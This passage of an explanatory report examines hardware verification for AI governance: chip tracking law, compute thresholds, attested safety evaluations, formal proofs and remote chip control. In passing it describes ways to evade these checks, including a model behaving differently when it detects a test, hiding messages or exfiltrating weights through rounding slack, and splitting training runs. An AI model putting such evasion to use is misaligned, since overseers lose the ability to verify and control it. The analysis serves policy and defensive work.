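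Nvidia, a member of the association, was apparently less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The feasibility objection is weaker against the June text, because audits need no new technology and could cover a data centre that has no internet connection.

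Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, also calculates that the Act might not require improved mechanisms until about four years after it passes. The June text is consistent with this estimate, since it allows two years for an assessment and two more for any new requirement.

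Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A customer in a forbidden country could rent and use an accelerator in an approved country over the internet. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official who says the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

### Judging an authorised job

A gate such as WADJET can ensure that an accelerator runs only jobs that an authority has approved, but the authority still has to know what it is approving. The two versions of the chemistry assistant run jobs of the same size, so an authority that saw only sizes and addresses would approve both. It would also need a hash of the weights and a check that the accelerator read those weights.

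Davidad suggests more specific rules, such as requiring safety evaluations for large computations, for reinforcement learning or for training on biological sequences. The last rule would require hardware to recognise biological data. DNA files normally use the letters A, C, G and T, but an operator could replace each letter with an unrelated word, and a model trained from scratch could still learn the same patterns. A proof that the checking circuit correctly searches for those letters would still hold, but the circuit would miss the data.

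### Whether 10^25 operations is the right limit

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the European Commission also uses 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Even if every accelerator reported its operation count truthfully, the regulator would still have to interpret the total.

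Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

C(t) = 10^25 × 2^(−t/8)

operations after t months. That is about 1.25 × 10^24 after two years, well below the threshold, and 10^23 after about four and a half years. The estimate is old and measures how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. But any steady improvement has the same effect on a fixed threshold.

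Operators can also split the work across several runs or models. The Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, so four successive runs of 3 × 10^24 operations on the same model exceed the limit. Hardware can add them up only if a record of the earlier runs stays with the weights, as in FlexHEG's logs. A developer could also train one model with 8 × 10^24 operations, have it write training text, and train a second model on that text with another 8 × 10^24. Whether the second model's total is 8 × 10^24 or at least 1.6 × 10^25 depends on whether the rule counts the computation used for the first model.

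Some of the most dangerous changes to a model take almost no computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. It notes that changes this small do not trigger the EU duties for whoever makes them. A limit on operations that is high enough to permit ordinary work would not catch the person who altered the chemistry assistant.

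A lower threshold would cover more models but be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They argue that the first two remain solvable as the computation needed for a violation falls, but that the third does not.

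Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. After two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 1,250 of the same chips could train an equally good model in the same time, in a building that satellites would probably miss.

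Other sources of information leave gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. A guarantee processor cannot count operations on chips that don't have one.

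IFP, a US think tank that supports hardware verification, calls training computation an important but imperfect proxy for a model's abilities. It therefore makes sense to use a training-computation threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to assume that every model below it is safe.

### What an attested evaluation proves

IFP proposes that hardware could confirm that a model passed a safety evaluation without revealing its weights. Today, an auditor must either receive the model or trust the developer's account. Attestation could show that the developer tested the same model it released and did not change the score.

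Davidad would go further and encrypt a model's weights during training, so that the developer could not extract or release them until the model had passed its tests. The hardware could also run a second AI system that attacked the model to look for failures.

None of this makes the test a good one. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to n independent test questions. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate on questions of the same kind is at most

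1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

For 10,000 questions the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300 harmful answers among a million similar requests. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for unusual questions, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A genuine attestation would contain the same perfect score in each case.

The attestation also covers only the model with the recorded hash. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the hardware would detect it. But a developer could keep the same weights, and therefore the same hash, while giving the model new instructions or connecting it to a laboratory robot that was not part of the evaluation.

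IFP lists the more ambitious aim of attesting that a model has *not* been trained on certain data, such as data relevant to biological weapons. This would require a complete record of the model's training data, including any used on other machines, and a reliable way to recognise the forbidden data.

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly. For a small image classifier, they can prove that no pixel change smaller than a set size will alter the answer for a given picture. They can state that property in simple mathematical terms, but they can't do the same for "does not help anybody build a weapon", because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and does next.

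### An unproved accelerator behind a proved controller

All four rules also depend on the accelerator, which the proofs leave out. Suppose engineers prove that a guarantee processor releases a model's weights only if the accelerator's reported count, R, is at most the limit, L. The rule limits the true count, N, so the proof has to assume that the accelerator never underreports (N ≤ R). Otherwise, N could exceed L even when R does not.

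Proving that an AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 is correct would be far harder than anything researchers have done for RISC-V cores. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and its RTL is secret. Outsiders also lack a full specification to compare it with. Nvidia documents an intermediate language called PTX, but its tools translate PTX into the chip's own instructions, for which it publishes only brief descriptions.

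The controller could instead check the accelerator's results. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to do this for matrix multiplication. To check whether A × B = C for n × n matrices, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. A wrong C fails the test at least half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests with a probability of at most about one in a million. A full multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, and one test takes about 6n². For n = 4,096, 20 tests take about one sixty-eighth as many operations as the multiplication.

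Freivalds's method shows that the result is right, but not that the accelerator did nothing else. An operator could submit correct results for the declared job while other parts of the chip trained a hidden model. The method also requires exact arithmetic, but accelerators usually round their results.

### Rounding and replay

In 16-bit "half precision", a common number format for AI, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart. The sum 2,048 + 1 is exactly halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule gives 2,048. The order of addition therefore matters:

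- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048 + 1 = 2,048
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,048 + 2 = 2,050

An accelerator splits a long sum among many small units and then combines their results. The order in which it combines them can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many users' requests the chip is processing together. Even without tampering, two runs can therefore give slightly different scores to the possible next tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

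In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. They traced the variation to the changing number of requests the server handled at once. After they rewrote the software so that this number no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

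In schemes such as the Secure Gateway Device, inspectors repeat a computation and compare hashes. An honest operator could fail this check, because a single changed bit gives a completely different hash. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing to use the same chips, software and order of operations, but the operator would lose some speed and freedom to make changes.

Alternatively, inspectors could accept any answer that rounding might explain, but this gives a dishonest operator room to hide messages. If two tokens are acceptable at one position in every 100, the operator can send one bit per 100 tokens by choosing between them. Cankaya's team considered a data centre with 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. If accomplices received all the output, they could collect 250 kilobytes of hidden data per second, or a terabyte of model weights in about 46 days.

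Exact integer arithmetic would avoid the problem for matrix multiplications, because the order of addition does not affect the result. Some models already use 8-bit integers for much of their computation, but they usually use formats that round for other steps.

### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that people can control AI systems smarter than themselves only if those systems provably meet human-written requirements. Their plan combines "provably compliant hardware" with programs that carry proofs of their own compliance. Because proofs are easy to check, a small, trusted checker could verify a proof from an untrusted AI system, as proof engines already do with invariants from language models.

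Davidad cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that proofs can defeat attackers in practice. He says the programme showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can build software "completely free of exploitable bugs". In one test, professional hackers had a foothold in the computer of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, but could not take control of it in six weeks.

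Little Bird is good evidence that verified software can keep a compromised component away from critical ones. But the hackers' failure is a test result from one team, and Davidad's broader claim rests on the proofs, which cover only specified properties of particular code. An AI data centre also runs much more software than Little Bird. Davidad would start by verifying Nvidia's drivers for the seL4 kernel, which he says would take a lot of work. Recent proofs about xv6 and out-of-order processors suggest that AI systems have made such work easier since he spoke in early 2025.

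Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. Proving that a machine will not cause a pandemic would require an accurate model of the relevant biology and accurate data on the conditions in which the machine starts. Dickson doubts that anyone will have these soon, and concludes that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term.

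Defenders of the approach accept that a guarantee depends on a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guarantee as a proof that a system meets a safety specification relative to a stated "world model", which describes how the system affects its surroundings. Engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, but a capable AI system or a hostile operator might look for mistakes in the model.

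On hardware, the two sides disagree most about physical attacks. Davidad argues that a secure enclosure should be possible because information can escape a volume only through its surface. Designers could list the ways heat, motion and electricity might carry information out, generate noise to mask any leak, and make the enclosure tamper-responsive.

This makes a secure enclosure plausible but does not show that any particular one covers every route. Power has to enter through the surface, and heat has to leave through it. Kimpson detected AI training from the current in one supply cable, so the enclosure would have to hide the workload from anyone measuring the electricity it draws. An enclosure also would not prevent Becker's dopant-level Trojans, which an attacker inserts before the chip is enclosed.

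Dickson's objection is weakest for a rule such as "no job starts without a valid approval", which concerns signals inside a digital circuit. A location check also relies on one well-understood law of physics and on protecting a key, which is difficult. An operation limit also depends on finding every chip. The objection is strongest for a claim that an AI system will do no harm, because the proof would need a model of the people who use the system. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proofs are easy to check does not help there, because the difficulty is deciding what to prove.

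### Surveillance, sovereignty and remote control

Hardware that can enforce rules on AI computation could also be used to enforce bad rules. Davidad tries to limit this danger by dividing control between the chip's owner and the authority that sets the rules. The owner should be able to trust that nobody can read or alter the data on the chip, and the authority should be able to trust that it can stop forbidden computations. The authority should have no secret way to switch off a particular customer, and its rules should be public, apart from some confidential details. It should also be able to give up powers permanently, for example by making it impossible to impose certain restrictions in future.

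This division protects owners from spying more than from coercion. An authority that could not read a hospital's data could still openly order the hospital's computers to stop. Proving the guarantee processor correct would not prevent this, because a correct processor obeys any properly signed order.

Recording a chip's location is less intrusive than reading its data, but it still reveals information about the owner. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every covered chip that leaves the country. Rehman wants these records to be compulsory because they could help inspectors enforce a future treaty. They would also show the US government where other countries do their AI computing. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a tracking mandate would create the impression of growing US government control over American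 AI technology.

Countries without their own chips have the most reason to worry about hardware controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. It still supports hardware controls, because they could allow models to spread more widely than a ban would, and argues that a multilateral body like the International Atomic Energy Agency should oversee them. Such a body would reduce the power of any one state, but a few companies under a few governments would still supply the chips.

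Pressure for remote control of chips is growing in the United States. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect. The June text neither directs the Commerce Department to require an off-switch nor forbids one.

Remote control also poses a technical dilemma over what chips should do when they lose contact with the authority. If they stop, an attack on the authority's servers could shut down honest data centres around the world. If they keep running, an operator can escape an emergency order by blocking the signal. A grace period before the chips stop reduces the first risk but increases the second. With a ten-minute period, short network failures could still shut down honest operators, while a three-month period would give an operator time to finish a large training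 run.
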